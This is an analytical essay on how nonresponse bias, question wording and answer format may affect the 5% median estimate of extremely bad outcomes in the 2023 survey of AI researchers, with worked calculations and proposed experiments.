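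These limits are certain but too wide to be much use. Even if 60% had responded, the first range would still have run from about 35% to 75%. Grace's team would have needed a response rate of more than 86% to guarantee that at least half of the people contacted would give an estimate of 5% or more.

Worst-case reasoning works much better for people who started the survey and didn't finish, because there were few of them in 2023. AI Impacts considers a case in which the least concerned 5% of participants left before the end, and the least concerned 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question about extinction. The true medians would then be the observed 47.5th percentile on the overall-impact question and the observed 45th percentile on the direct questions, both of which are still 5%. Dropouts therefore can't explain the 2023 median, and any serious nonresponse bias must come from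 people who never began the survey.

### What a modest difference would do

More realistic calculations use the response ratio, which is how many times likelier one opinion group is to answer than another. They also use odds, meaning the share of people in a group divided by the share outside it:

odds among respondents = odds in the population × response ratio

Among respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% and 42.2% gave less, a ratio of 1.37. If people who would give at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up half of the population. If they were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond, the true median would be below 5%.

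A ratio of 1.37 would arise if 17.4% of the worried researchers and 12.7% of the others took the survey, which is a correlation of only about 0.07 between being worried and taking part. Sampling error is a much smaller threat. With 2,704 answers, it could shift the 57.8% by about two points either way, but the share would have to drop by almost eight points for the median to fall.

The table shows what several response ratios would imply for the population. Each column compares people who gave at least that answer with those who gave less.

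| Response ratio | "Extremely bad" at least 5% | "Extremely bad" at least 10% | "Extremely bad" at least 25% | General version at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 58% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| 1.37 | 50% | 31% | 8% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 29% | 7% | 37% |
| 2 | 41% | 23% | 5% | 31% |
| 3 | 31% | 17% | 4% | 23% |
| 5 | 22% | 11% | 2% | 15% |

If the median fell below 5%, it would probably land on 1, 2 or 3%, since people favour such numbers, and would be unlikely to go straight to zero. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave a non-zero probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, so at most 36% can have given the extremely bad outcome a zero. Even if all 36% did, the median would reach zero only if people who gave 5% or more were at least about 1.9 times as likely to respond as those who gave less.

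Selective response could also explain the gap between the ESPAI and Zhang's 2019 survey. The two populations may have held the same opinions, with worried researchers somewhat keener to take the ESPAI. In that case, the two surveys' response ratios would need to differ by a factor of at least 1.37 to put one median at 5% and the other below it. No published evidence shows such a difference, but one of that size is plausible.

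Selective response could also have lowered the median, if worried researchers were less likely to respond. For the true median to be 10%, people who gave "extremely bad" less than 10% would have to be 1.63 times as likely to respond as the others. On the general version of the direct question, the median was 5% but 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, so a factor of only 1.13 would be enough.

In some groups of respondents, the share who gave "extremely bad" at least 5% is already close to or below one half. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a share of 62.3% among people with at least 100 citations, 51.4% among those with ten or more years in their current field, and 48% among those with twenty or more. The median for the last group was therefore below 5% even without correcting for selective response, and correcting for a response ratio of 1.06 would bring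 the ten-year group's share down to one half. AI Impacts is right that seniority makes little difference to opinions, but when the share is this close to one half, a small difference is enough to move the median across 5%.

A single ratio is a simplification, because selection may come mostly from a few people with strong feelings. Suppose a small group of enthusiasts, too few to affect the median of the whole population, were especially eager to take the survey and all gave at least 5%, while everyone else's decision to respond didn't depend on their opinion. For the population median to be below 5%, the enthusiasts would have to make up about 16% of respondents, or roughly 420 of the 2,704.

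A boycott by sceptics could do the same. If the boycotters would all have given less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, about 2,500 people, or 16% of the nonrespondents, would need to have refused because of their views. AI Impacts gives 10% as a very rough figure for such refusals, but doubts that it is so high. At 10%, the share giving at least 5% would be about 53%.

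On the general version, answers had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 points. Assuming a similar spread in the whole population, the correlation of 0.07 that brings the median to its tipping point would also inflate the mean by three to four points. The corrected mean would be between 12% and 13%, still far above the median.

### The argument over a plausible ratio

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to lilly's objection about nonresponse on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI Impacts had posted the 2023 results. He asked how large the bias was supposed to be. He took the share of respondents who gave at least 10% to be about 40%, and pointed out that if such people were three times as likely to respond as others, the correct share would be roughly 20%. He called that a significant revision, but comparable to other sources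 of error in the survey.

Christiano thought a threefold ratio implausibly large and said he would be "pretty surprised" by even a twofold one. The invitation described a survey about progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to affect so strongly who answered. He also argued that paying people should make their opinions matter less to whether they responded. The largest differences in response rate he knew of between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5-fold, and he thought that a reasonable guess for opinions too. With that ratio, the true figure might be 30% or 50% instead of 40%.

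He added that a twofold effect would imply a "piranha problem", a statisticians' term for why it is hard to believe that many factors each have a large effect on the same behaviour. Many things could influence whether a researcher fills in a questionnaire, including workload, curiosity and interest in earning $50. If each of them doubled the response rate, their combined effect would be implausibly large, which is a reason for some scepticism that any particular one does.

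In reply, lilly wrote that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about bias, and that some leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. With a response rate of 15% and good reason to expect bias, lilly wrote, "you really cannot rule this out". Respondents were probably younger, lower-paid and more likely to work at universities, and may have known the earlier AI Impacts surveys. Two computer science professors had also given lilly the impression that their colleagues were less concerned than the survey suggests. But lilly did not give a ratio, and ended by saying that progress would require a deeper look at the research on nonresponse.

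Christiano's argument about the 40% is stronger than the other side's. Nobody can rule out a large bias, but that is no reason to think there is one, and the medical journals' threshold isn't an estimate of the bias. A few professors' conversations are also a much more selective sample than the survey.

His argument is weaker for the median, however. A ratio of 1.5, which he considers an ordinary effect, would put the median on the overall-impact question below 5%. Even a twofold ratio is less extraordinary than it sounds, because for the people who gave at least 10%, it corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.14 between opinion and participation. And opinions about AI risk are more than a minor influence on the decision to respond, at least for people who know what the survey is famous for.

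Demographic differences in response rates are a poor guide to the ratio. Suppose that academics and industry researchers are equally numerous, that academics are 1.5 times as likely to respond, and that 60% of academics but only 50% of industry researchers would give at least 5%. The true share would be 55%, and the survey would find 56%. The bias is only one percentage point, despite the large difference in response rates, because the groups' opinions aren't very different. But even when demographic bias is this small, opinion could directly affect who responds within each group, which is what lilly was worried about.

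Christiano also argued that nonresponse interferes less with comparisons between questions or between years. This certainly holds for the randomly assigned wordings, since the same kind of people saw each version. Comparisons between years are reliable only if the selection stays the same. For example, a response ratio 1.5 times as high in 2022 as in 2023 would account for the whole ten-point fall in the share giving "extremely bad" at least 10%. But a change in who responded should also have lowered the answers to the direct questions, and those barely moved, which is evidence against this explanation.

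Both sides thought that paying respondents more could help resolve the question of nonresponse bias. lilly suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. If 30% answered, this would cost $120,000, compared with about $139,000 for paying every 2023 respondent $50. Grace replied that her team had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate", which lilly found hard to believe. AI Impacts nevertheless lists paying some respondents much more as a way to estimate the bias.

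Such an experiment could detect quite a small bias if the higher payment persuaded typical nonrespondents to answer. Suppose the true share giving at least 5% is one half, so the response ratio in 2023 was 1.37. The share among nonrespondents would then be about 49%. If higher pay doubled the response rate to 30%, and the additional respondents resembled the other nonrespondents, the survey would find about 53% instead of 58%. With 1,200 answers, that gap would be well over twice its standard error. The experiment would miss the bias if $100 only attracted more people like those who already answer for $50.

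### How small the worried minority could be

The share of researchers who gave at least 10% is much harder to attribute to selective response than the median is. For the true share on the overall-impact question to be 10% instead of 38%, the response ratio would have to be about 5.5, with 57% of the worried researchers taking the survey and only 10% of the others. A 57% response rate would be very surprising for any large group of researchers emailed about "the future of AI progress".

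The ratio also cannot exceed about 10, because at that point practically every worried researcher on the list must have responded. The true share is then at its worst-case minimum of 5.7%, or the roughly 1,030 respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance. All of them had recently published at one of six leading venues. At a ratio of 3, which Christiano considered implausibly large, about one in six of the researchers with working addresses would be worried, or some 3,100 people.

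## Evidence on who answered and who did not

If worried researchers were just 1.37 times as likely as others to take the 2023 ESPAI, the true median on the overall-impact question would be below 5%. Opinions about risk could have affected participation at several points. Researchers might have guessed the topic from the invitation, ignored the invitation because they found AI's future uninteresting, or quit when they saw the questions. The evidence on these effects is fairly good for people who started the survey but much weaker for the 85% who didn't.

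### What the invitation gave away

The 2023 invitation did not mention risks, but it named some of the organisers and their affiliations (the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts) and linked to earlier waves of the survey. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people who looked into these details, or already knew the survey, could tell what it was about. They add that this was becoming more likely because the earlier waves had attracted so much publicity.

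Grace doubts that the links in the survey invitations mattered much. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she notes that the abstract of the 2016 paper covers only timelines, and that the web page about the 2022 wave takes a while to get to extinction. That page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), begins with several paragraphs on methods, but the second item in its summary of results is the 5% median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", so anyone who clicked the link and scrolled for half a minute would have seen it. Most people probably don't click on links in survey invitations, though people with strong feelings about AI might be more inclined to.

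The organisers' names could also have revealed the topic. In 2022 Grace tried different combinations of logos on the invitations, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for warning about extinction, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied existential risks. Some invitations had no logo. All the combinations had response rates of 8–9% before repeated reminders raised the overall rate to about 17%. Response rates varied more with the affiliations named in the email, but with no obvious pattern. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford with FHI. Grace says this was not a careful experiment. She sent small batches one after another, changed other parts of the email at the same time, and concentrated on whichever versions seemed promising.

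A bigger problem is that the trial measured how many people responded, not what they thought. If a MIRI logo attracted twenty worried researchers and put off twenty sceptics, the response rate would stay the same but the results would change. Grace doesn't report whether people who saw different logos gave different answers.

The 2016 wave is better evidence. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, yet the median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. The mean was 9%, the same as in 2023, when the survey was much better known. If fame had drawn in worried researchers or driven away sceptics, these estimates should have risen, unless opinion in the field moved the other way. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority did rise, from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. This fits the fame explanation, but the field may simply have become keener on safety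 research.

Grace also argues that researchers educated in the United States should be more likely to recognise the organisers than those educated in Asia. On the direct questions about extinction, the median was 5% for those who had studied in North America and 10% for those who had studied in Asia. If recognition were inflating the answers, one would expect the opposite pattern, although regional differences in opinion could hide a small effect.

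### What the $50 payment did

The team tested payment before sending the main 2023 survey. It picked two random groups of 1,003 email addresses and offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to only one of them. Four days later the paid group's response rate was "substantially higher", so the team offered the money to everyone, including the group initially offered nothing. Neither the journal article nor AI Impacts' page on the survey gives the two response rates.

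Payment increased the number of responses, but it is unclear whether it brought in people with different opinions. Offering $50 weakens the link between opinion and participation if it persuades people who don't care about the subject, but not if it raises all response rates by the same proportion.

Comparing the two groups' answers could in principle have settled this, but the pilot was too small. Even with 150 responses from each group, the difference in the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance would have had a standard error of almost six percentage points. Only a gap of about twelve points or more would have been clearly distinguishable from sampling error.

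The $50 payment may have made participation depend less on opinion and more on income, since it probably appeals more to students than to well-paid company researchers. In some countries, the payment service only allowed respondents to donate the money to charity.

### Who opened the survey and left

In 2023, 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, about when machines could fully automate the job of AI researcher, got answers from 90%. Nobody skipped the overall-impact question, probably because the software didn't let people continue without answering it.

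Grace also infers from this that few researchers disliked questions about extinction enough to refuse the whole survey. If many had, some who hadn't guessed the topic should have quit on reaching those questions, and hardly any did. The argument is reasonable, but the direct questions about extinction came near the end, when respondents had already done most of the work for their $50. Someone who would put up with an annoying question at that point might still have deleted the invitation if they had known the survey would ask it.

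The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, may have been one of them. AI Impacts considers the potential bias from this group small, but in the worst case it could have affected the median. If all 492 would have given "extremely bad" less than 5%, adding them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 48.9%, and the median would fall below 5%. That share would drop below one half only if at least 93% of the 492 would have given less than 5%, compared with 42% of the people who stayed. Many of the 492 probably ran out of time or interest, so their absence alone is unlikely to have changed the median.

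The 2022 wave is harder to defend. Only 73% of respondents finished it, and 179 of the 738 didn't answer the overall-impact question. If all 179 would have given "extremely bad" a probability below 5%, the median for all 738 would be the 34th percentile of the answers received. That would be above zero, because only 25% of those who answered gave 0%, but it could easily be 1% or 2%. The share giving at least 10% would fall from 48% to 36%.

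Selective dropout in 2022 could in principle explain the whole decline in that share, to 38% in 2023, but only if more than nine in ten of the missing people would have answered below 10%. It should also have raised the 2022 answers to the direct questions, but those were almost the same as in 2023.

It isn't clear why so many people quit the 2022 survey partway through. Researchers who had taken part in an earlier survey got a slightly longer questionnaire, which might have tired some of them, and the team changed the order of the questions before the 2023 survey. AI Impacts doesn't say where in the questionnaire people stopped. If they stopped near the start, during the long series of questions about timelines, there would be little reason to suspect that their opinions about risk made them quit.

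### Comparing respondents with nonrespondents

To find out what kinds of people did not answer the 2023 survey, the team took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. It used public sources to estimate each person's gender, region, citation count and PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Four groups were underrepresented among respondents.

| Group | How underrepresented | How its members answered | Likely effect on the reported risk |
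|---|---|---|---|
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Median of 5%, the same as for academics | Little or none |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents | Fewer extreme expectations, good or bad | Slightly too high |
| Researchers with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee | 59% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, against 57.8% overall | Very slightly too low |
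| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee | Median of 10% on the direct questions, against 5% for North America and Europe | Too low |

The preprint by Grace and colleagues compared all four groups with the average invitee (the "base rate"), but the journal version changed the comparison for industry researchers and women. The change makes little difference. At a 15% response rate, a group that is 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents is about 65% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

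None of these gaps could distort the result much. Women made up about a tenth of the people in the comparison. If they were 10% of the nonrespondents and 6.6% of the respondents, correcting the imbalance would shift about three percentage points of weight from men to women. Even if the share who gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5% were 30 points lower among women than among men, the overall share would change by only about one point. The gap in women's participation may also be partly due to chance, since about 24 women responded and 59 did not.

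The result for Asia suggests that the survey could have underestimated concern, but the response rate and the median may not describe the same people. According to the journal article, the response rate is for people in Asia, while the median of 10% is for people who did their undergraduate degree there, many of whom presumably now work in North America or Europe. On the overall-impact question, the median for "extremely bad" is 5% in every region.

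Industry researchers were somewhat more hopeful than academics about good outcomes. Their median estimate was 12.75% for "extremely good", compared with 10% among academics, and 30% for "on balance good", compared with 25%. More responses from industry would therefore have made the survey results slightly more optimistic, but would not necessarily have changed the estimates of catastrophe.

However, this comparison can't rule out selection by opinion. Suppose that half the members of every demographic group are worried, and that 18% of the worried members respond but only 12% of the others. The response rate is then 15% in every group, so the respondents match the full list on gender, region, citations and sector. But 60% of the respondents are worried, compared with 50% of the full list. Weighting by these traits wouldn't correct the difference, because no group is underrepresented. The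 comparison would be more informative if these traits predicted opinions, but most of them barely do.

### What people said about refusing

In 2024 the team included a link that people could use to explain why they didn't want to take part. Twelve people replied, out of tens of thousands. Two of them gave several reasons, including a wish to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One concern was that the survey would support efforts to slow AI down, and another was that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems".

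AI Impacts bases its very rough figure of 10% for refusals motivated by opinion on this. Two out of twelve is actually 17%, slightly more than the 16% of nonrespondents who would have had to boycott the 2023 survey to pull the median below 5%. But with a sample of twelve, the true share could be anything from about 2% to nearly 50%, and people who explain a refusal probably have stronger opinions than those who ignore the email. Grace also notes that "don't have time" can conceal a difference of opinion, if the person would have found time for a subject that worried them.

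Grace reports that AI safety researchers often know about the survey, and that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. So there is anecdotal evidence that enthusiasts joined and sceptics refused. Both kinds of selection would raise the estimates, but the anecdotes don't show how many people were involved.

### Respondents who had thought little about the topic

The best argument against a large bias rests on the answers of respondents who had no particular interest in the subject. The survey asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, with options from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine").

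10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Grace treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belonged to the AI safety community, since its members would almost certainly choose that answer. Unusually eager people would have had to make up about 16% of respondents to raise the median to 5%, so the safety community seems too small to have done it.

Grace then looks only at respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the topic, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median across the direct questions about extinction was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" was 9%. On the overall-impact question, both groups gave a median probability of 5% to "extremely bad" outcomes.

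Respondents who could barely remember thinking about the topic are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about it. They are also less likely to have known the organisers or the survey's reputation. If the only distortion were that interested people responded more often, the median would stay at 5%, because replacing interested respondents with uninterested ones would add people whose own median is 5%.

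The argument is weaker against selection among researchers who have hardly thought about advanced AI. One of them can still find it vaguely alarming, especially in the autumn of 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT and open letters about extinction. Another might find the subject silly and delete an email about "the future of AI progress". Both would have chosen "very little", but only the first would have responded. It is a separate problem whether a number from someone who has barely considered the question expresses a belief at all.

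Because so many people answer exactly 5%, the median also doesn't show whether 51% or 65% of this group gave at least 5%. At 51%, a very slight selection effect would be enough to change the result.

The figures in the preprint's table that seems to provide the missing detail can't be right as labelled. According to the table, 34% of the 621 people who had thought little, and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot, gave "extremely bad" a probability greater than 10%. That would be about 1,000 people. Across the whole survey, only 38% of the 2,704 people who answered, or about 1,030, gave 10% or more. Both figures could be correct only if almost nobody among the more than 900 people who had thought "a moderate amount" gave 10% or more.

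The table is labelled as the share of each group who gave more than 10%, but it may be mislabelled and may instead show the share who gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. The average of 34% and 71%, weighted by group size, is 57.7%, and 57.8% of all respondents gave at least 5%. However, neither reading fits the medians reported in the same paper. If only 34% of those who had thought little gave at least 5%, their median would be below 5%, but the reported median is 5%. If 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than 10%, their median would be above 10%, but the reported median is not.

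The journal version repeats both the table and the medians that contradict it. The error matters because correcting it could strengthen or seriously weaken Grace's defence. If 34% really is the share of uninterested respondents who gave at least 5%, their median answer on the overall-impact question was below 5%, and interested respondents raised the overall median. The 5% median on the direct questions would not change, since the table doesn't cover those. The survey team has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could recalculate the shares. Until someone does, the 34% and 71% shouldn't be used as evidence for either side.

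There is no benchmark for how much the average AI researcher has thought about the topic. If the paper's counts are right, about four in ten respondents had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal". That share could be normal for people who publish on AI, or it could mean that interested people were much more likely to respond.

### How to measure the bias directly

All of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns traits, interest or behaviour rather than nonrespondents' opinions. AI Impacts has raised the idea of much higher payments, and a cheaper version would focus on people who had already ignored the survey. The team could pick 400 of them at random and offer each $200 to answer only the overall-impact question.

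If 240 replied, the rewards would cost $48,000, about a third of the cost of offering every 2023 respondent $50. The share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5% would have a standard error of about three percentage points, which is probably precise enough to detect a bias that could have moved the median. The 160 people who still had not answered would leave some doubt, but far less than there is now.

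Another experiment could randomly assign half the invitations to mention "the future of AI progress" and the other half to mention "risks from advanced AI, including human extinction". If the two groups of respondents gave similar answers, opinions about risk would seem to have little influence on who responds, even when the topic is obvious. A large difference would show that the vague wording matters, and that any clues in it could be biasing who responds. With as many respondents as in 2023, the team could detect a difference of four or five percentage points in the share of respondents whose estimate is at least 5%.

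Researchers could check for nonresponse bias without a new survey by comparing early and late respondents. In 2022 about half of the responses arrived only after reminders, and people who need several reminders may resemble those who never respond. If later respondents were less worried than early ones, the survey may overstate concern among the researchers it contacted. The published appendix on participation bias doesn't make this comparison.

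The team could also check how many respondents and nonrespondents had signed the open letters about AI risk that appeared in 2023, before the survey. It knows whom it invited and has already looked up a sample of both groups. Signatories are few and unusually worried, but their response rate would give the first direct estimate of how much more likely worried researchers are to take part.

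## What outcome the question describes

Better data on nonresponse would show whose opinion the 5% median represents, but not which outcome it refers to. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, every catastrophe question Grace's team asked combined human extinction with other outcomes, so the median can't be an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The answers are also slightly inconsistent with each other, which suggests that some respondents reacted to the wording as well as to the event it described.

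### Where one outcome ends and another begins

The survey's phrase "extremely bad" could cover extinction, permanent disempowerment and a mass-death catastrophe. Permanent disempowerment can leave any number of people alive, but without control of their future. A mass-death catastrophe kills a huge number of people but leaves enough survivors to rebuild.

If AI systems killed almost everyone and kept 10,000 people in a reserve, humanity would not be extinct, but few people would consider that much better. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team worded the direct questions broadly to include "scenarios that are effectively the end of humanity", even if some people are still alive.

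A harder case is a world in which everyone lives a long and comfortable life, but AI systems make all the important decisions and nobody can ever take that power back. This outcome is permanent, but the direct questions also require it to be "similarly" severe, and whether it is depends on how much a respondent values control compared with comfort. On the overall-impact question, two researchers who agree on everything that will happen could still give very different answers. One might count this future as "extremely bad" and the other as "extremely good", because the example for "extremely good" is rapid growth in human flourishing.

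An outcome can also be extremely bad without disempowering humanity. A dictator with obedient AI systems might rule the world forever, which would be terrible for almost everyone, but a human would still be in charge. The direct questions also exclude a pandemic that kills three billion people if civilisation later recovers, because the disaster isn't permanent. The overall-impact question concerns the "long run", so respondents could reasonably disagree about whether such a disaster counts as "extremely bad".

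| Future | Literal extinction? | General version? | Control version? | "Extremely bad"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that nobody can control kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| AI systems kill almost everyone and keep 10,000 people in a reserve | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People live in comfort, but AI systems rule permanently | No | Depends on "severe" | Depends on "severe" | Depends on the respondent's values |
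| A dictator uses obedient AI systems to rule forever | No | Unclear | Probably not | Yes |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic that kills three billion people, and civilisation recovers | No | No | No | Unclear |

### Why 5% is not an extinction estimate

A respondent with consistent beliefs can't think extinction is more likely than "extinction or disempowerment". Someone who gave 5% on the general version could therefore put the chance of AI causing extinction anywhere from zero to 5%, so the 5% median is at most an upper limit for extinction alone.

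Grace lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. Her evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability is informal. Some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and AI researchers she hears from often seem more concerned about other problems. She adds that simplifying the outcome to "risk of extinction" may mislead people more than they would expect, because "extinction" can bring to mind different causes than "disempowerment" does. Someone who reads "extinction" may picture engineered viruses or killer robots, whereas disempowerment could happen as companies and governments gradually hand decisions to machines.

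The survey's own paper makes the misreading easy, because it presents the direct questions under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and mentions only extinction in the caption of its results table. Grace and colleagues argue that the answers to the direct questions were close to those for "extremely bad", which might suggest that respondents who chose "extremely bad" mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. But two sets of outcomes can be equally likely without being the same, and the means weren't close in 2023 anyway, at 16.2% for the general version and 9% for "extremely bad". Even if the argument were right, it wouldn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

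The team could settle much of this by changing one question. It already randomly assigns each respondent one of three direct questions, so it could replace the 100-year version with one about extinction alone. With as many respondents as in 2023, a difference of about five percentage points in the share giving at least 10% would be large enough to distinguish from chance.

### Whether the answers fit together

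In 2023 the mean answer was higher for the control version of the question (19.4%) than for the general version (16.2%), although loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered the two versions, so chance could explain the gap, but the published spreads make that unlikely.

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. This is 23/√1,321, or 0.63 points, for the general version and 26/√661, or 1.01 points, for the control version. Because the two groups are separate, the standard error of the gap between their means is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or about 1.19 points. The gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 standard errors, and a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

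The 2022 results show the same pattern, with a gap of 4.8 points and a standard error of 2.7. That wouldn't be convincing alone, but weighting the two years by their precision gives a combined gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

This is good evidence of an inconsistency, but the inconsistency is small compared with the disagreement among respondents, whose answers have a standard deviation of 23 points or more. The share of respondents giving at least 10% differs between the two versions by less than two standard errors.

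On the other hand, consistent respondents should have given a noticeably lower estimate for the control version, unless they thought loss of control was practically the only danger. They evidently didn't, since 73% said in another part of the survey that AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came only seventh. If respondents thought a quarter of the catastrophic risk didn't involve loss of control, the mean for the control version should have been about 12%, and the wording would have raised it by about seven points instead of three.

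Answers to the overall-impact question are also hard to reconcile with answers to the general version. Only the overall-impact question told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which should make an AI catastrophe more likely if it changes anything. Yet its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general version. The paper doesn't give a standard deviation for the 9%, but with that mean it can't exceed 28.6 points. Even at that maximum, the gap would be more than eight standard errors.

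To see how odd this is, suppose a respondent thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, and take both means at face value. The total risk is the risk with HLMI and the risk without it, each weighted by how likely that situation is:

16.2% = 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × *x*

Solving for *x* gives 45%, so catastrophe would be five times as likely if HLMI never arrived. This is logically possible, since a weaker AI system could destroy humanity before anyone built HLMI, but more than half of the total risk would then have to come from AI weaker than HLMI.

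A more natural explanation is that the two questions cover different outcomes. A respondent might give 9% to horrific futures and another 7% to permanent but comfortable rule by machines, which they would rate as "on balance bad" or even good on the overall-impact question. Those answers would be consistent, and over 40% of the probability on the general version (7 of 16 points) would belong to futures that the respondent didn't consider extremely bad.

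Nearly everyone answered both the overall-impact question and a direct one, so researchers could use the published data to check whether individuals' answers conflict, instead of comparing averages.

The mean answer to the 100-year version was 14.4%. This is lower than the mean for the general version, as it should be, by 1.8 points, or about 1.7 standard errors. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was also lower, by about six points, or roughly two and a half standard errors, which is somewhat better evidence that respondents noticed the time limit.

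Whether a reduction this small makes sense depends on when respondents expect advanced AI. Taken literally, the means imply that nearly 90% of the risk falls within the next century. That is reasonable for people who expect HLMI by mid-century, but it would be strange for people who think full automation is more than 90 years away. The survey's respondents appeared to hold either view, depending on how Grace's team asked them.

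### Why a narrower event can get a higher number

The best-known explanation is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice at university. Asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

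Another of their experiments is closer to the ESPAI because different people saw each version. Some estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The typical answer was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in diplomatic relations between the Soviet Union and the United States than another group gave to a break for any reason.

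Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how coherent a story is. An earthquake gives the flood a cause, which makes it easier to imagine. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" could do the same for extinction, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a cause themselves. The size of the effect is also plausible, since mentioning the earthquake raised the typical estimate by about 40% and the control wording raised the mean by about 20%.

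This also explains why the 100-year limit didn't raise the answers. The limit makes the event more specific too, but it adds no cause and doesn't make the story easier to imagine. The conjunction fallacy does little to explain the gap between the general version and the overall-impact question, however, because neither wording describes in more detail how the catastrophe happens.

Some respondents may have misread the control version rather than misjudged the probability. They were asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction, and could have taken this to mean the probability of extinction if humans can't control these systems. Someone who sees a 20% chance of losing control and a 50% chance of catastrophe if that happens should answer 10% to the question Grace's team intended, but would answer 50% under this misreading. If 8% of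 respondents misread the question and gave answers 40 points higher as a result, the mean would rise by the observed 3.2 points. The team tested its questions by having people think aloud as they answered, which should have caught a very common misreading but might have missed one this rare.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994), offers a broader explanation. It treats a probability judgment as a comparison of how much evidence comes to mind for each possibility. If *s*(A) is the support for a description A, and *s*(B) is the support for the alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

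*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Support, the judged strength of the evidence for a possibility, depends on how an event is described, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description that covers several possibilities without naming them gets at most as much support as those possibilities get in total when they are named. In one experiment, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58%. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. Naming the possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of things they would otherwise overlook.

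"Future AI advances" covers loss of control, terrorism, war and much else without naming any of it. According to support theory, answers to separate questions about each of these routes would add up to more than the 16.2% for the general version. The theory also allows a single route to get a higher estimate than the general version, because it sets no lower limit on the support for the whole, but it doesn't predict this. The conjunction fallacy therefore better explains the loss-of-control version's high mean.

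It better explains the difference between answers to the general version and the overall-impact question. The overall-impact question's wording, "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", names only extinction, while the general version names both extinction and disempowerment. Mentioning disempowerment could remind respondents of futures they hadn't considered, and so raise their answers. If so, answers to separate questions about extinction and disempowerment would probably add up to more than the answer to the combined question, and subtracting a separate answer from the combined one would not reliably show how much of the 5% is extinction.

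### What the answer format can do

The overall-impact question differs from the direct ones in format as well as content. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes instead of entering one number. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people answering this kind of question tend to start by giving every category the same probability and then don't adjust enough for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how many categories the researchers offer. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

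A simple version of their account is:

answer = *w* × (1/*n*) + (1 − *w*) × belief

Here *n* is the number of categories and *w* is the weight on the equal split. With five categories, the equal split gives each one 20%. A researcher who believes the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 1% but puts a 20% weight on the equal split would answer 4.8%, which they would probably round to 5%. The format alone could therefore raise a 1% estimate to the survey's headline number of 5%.

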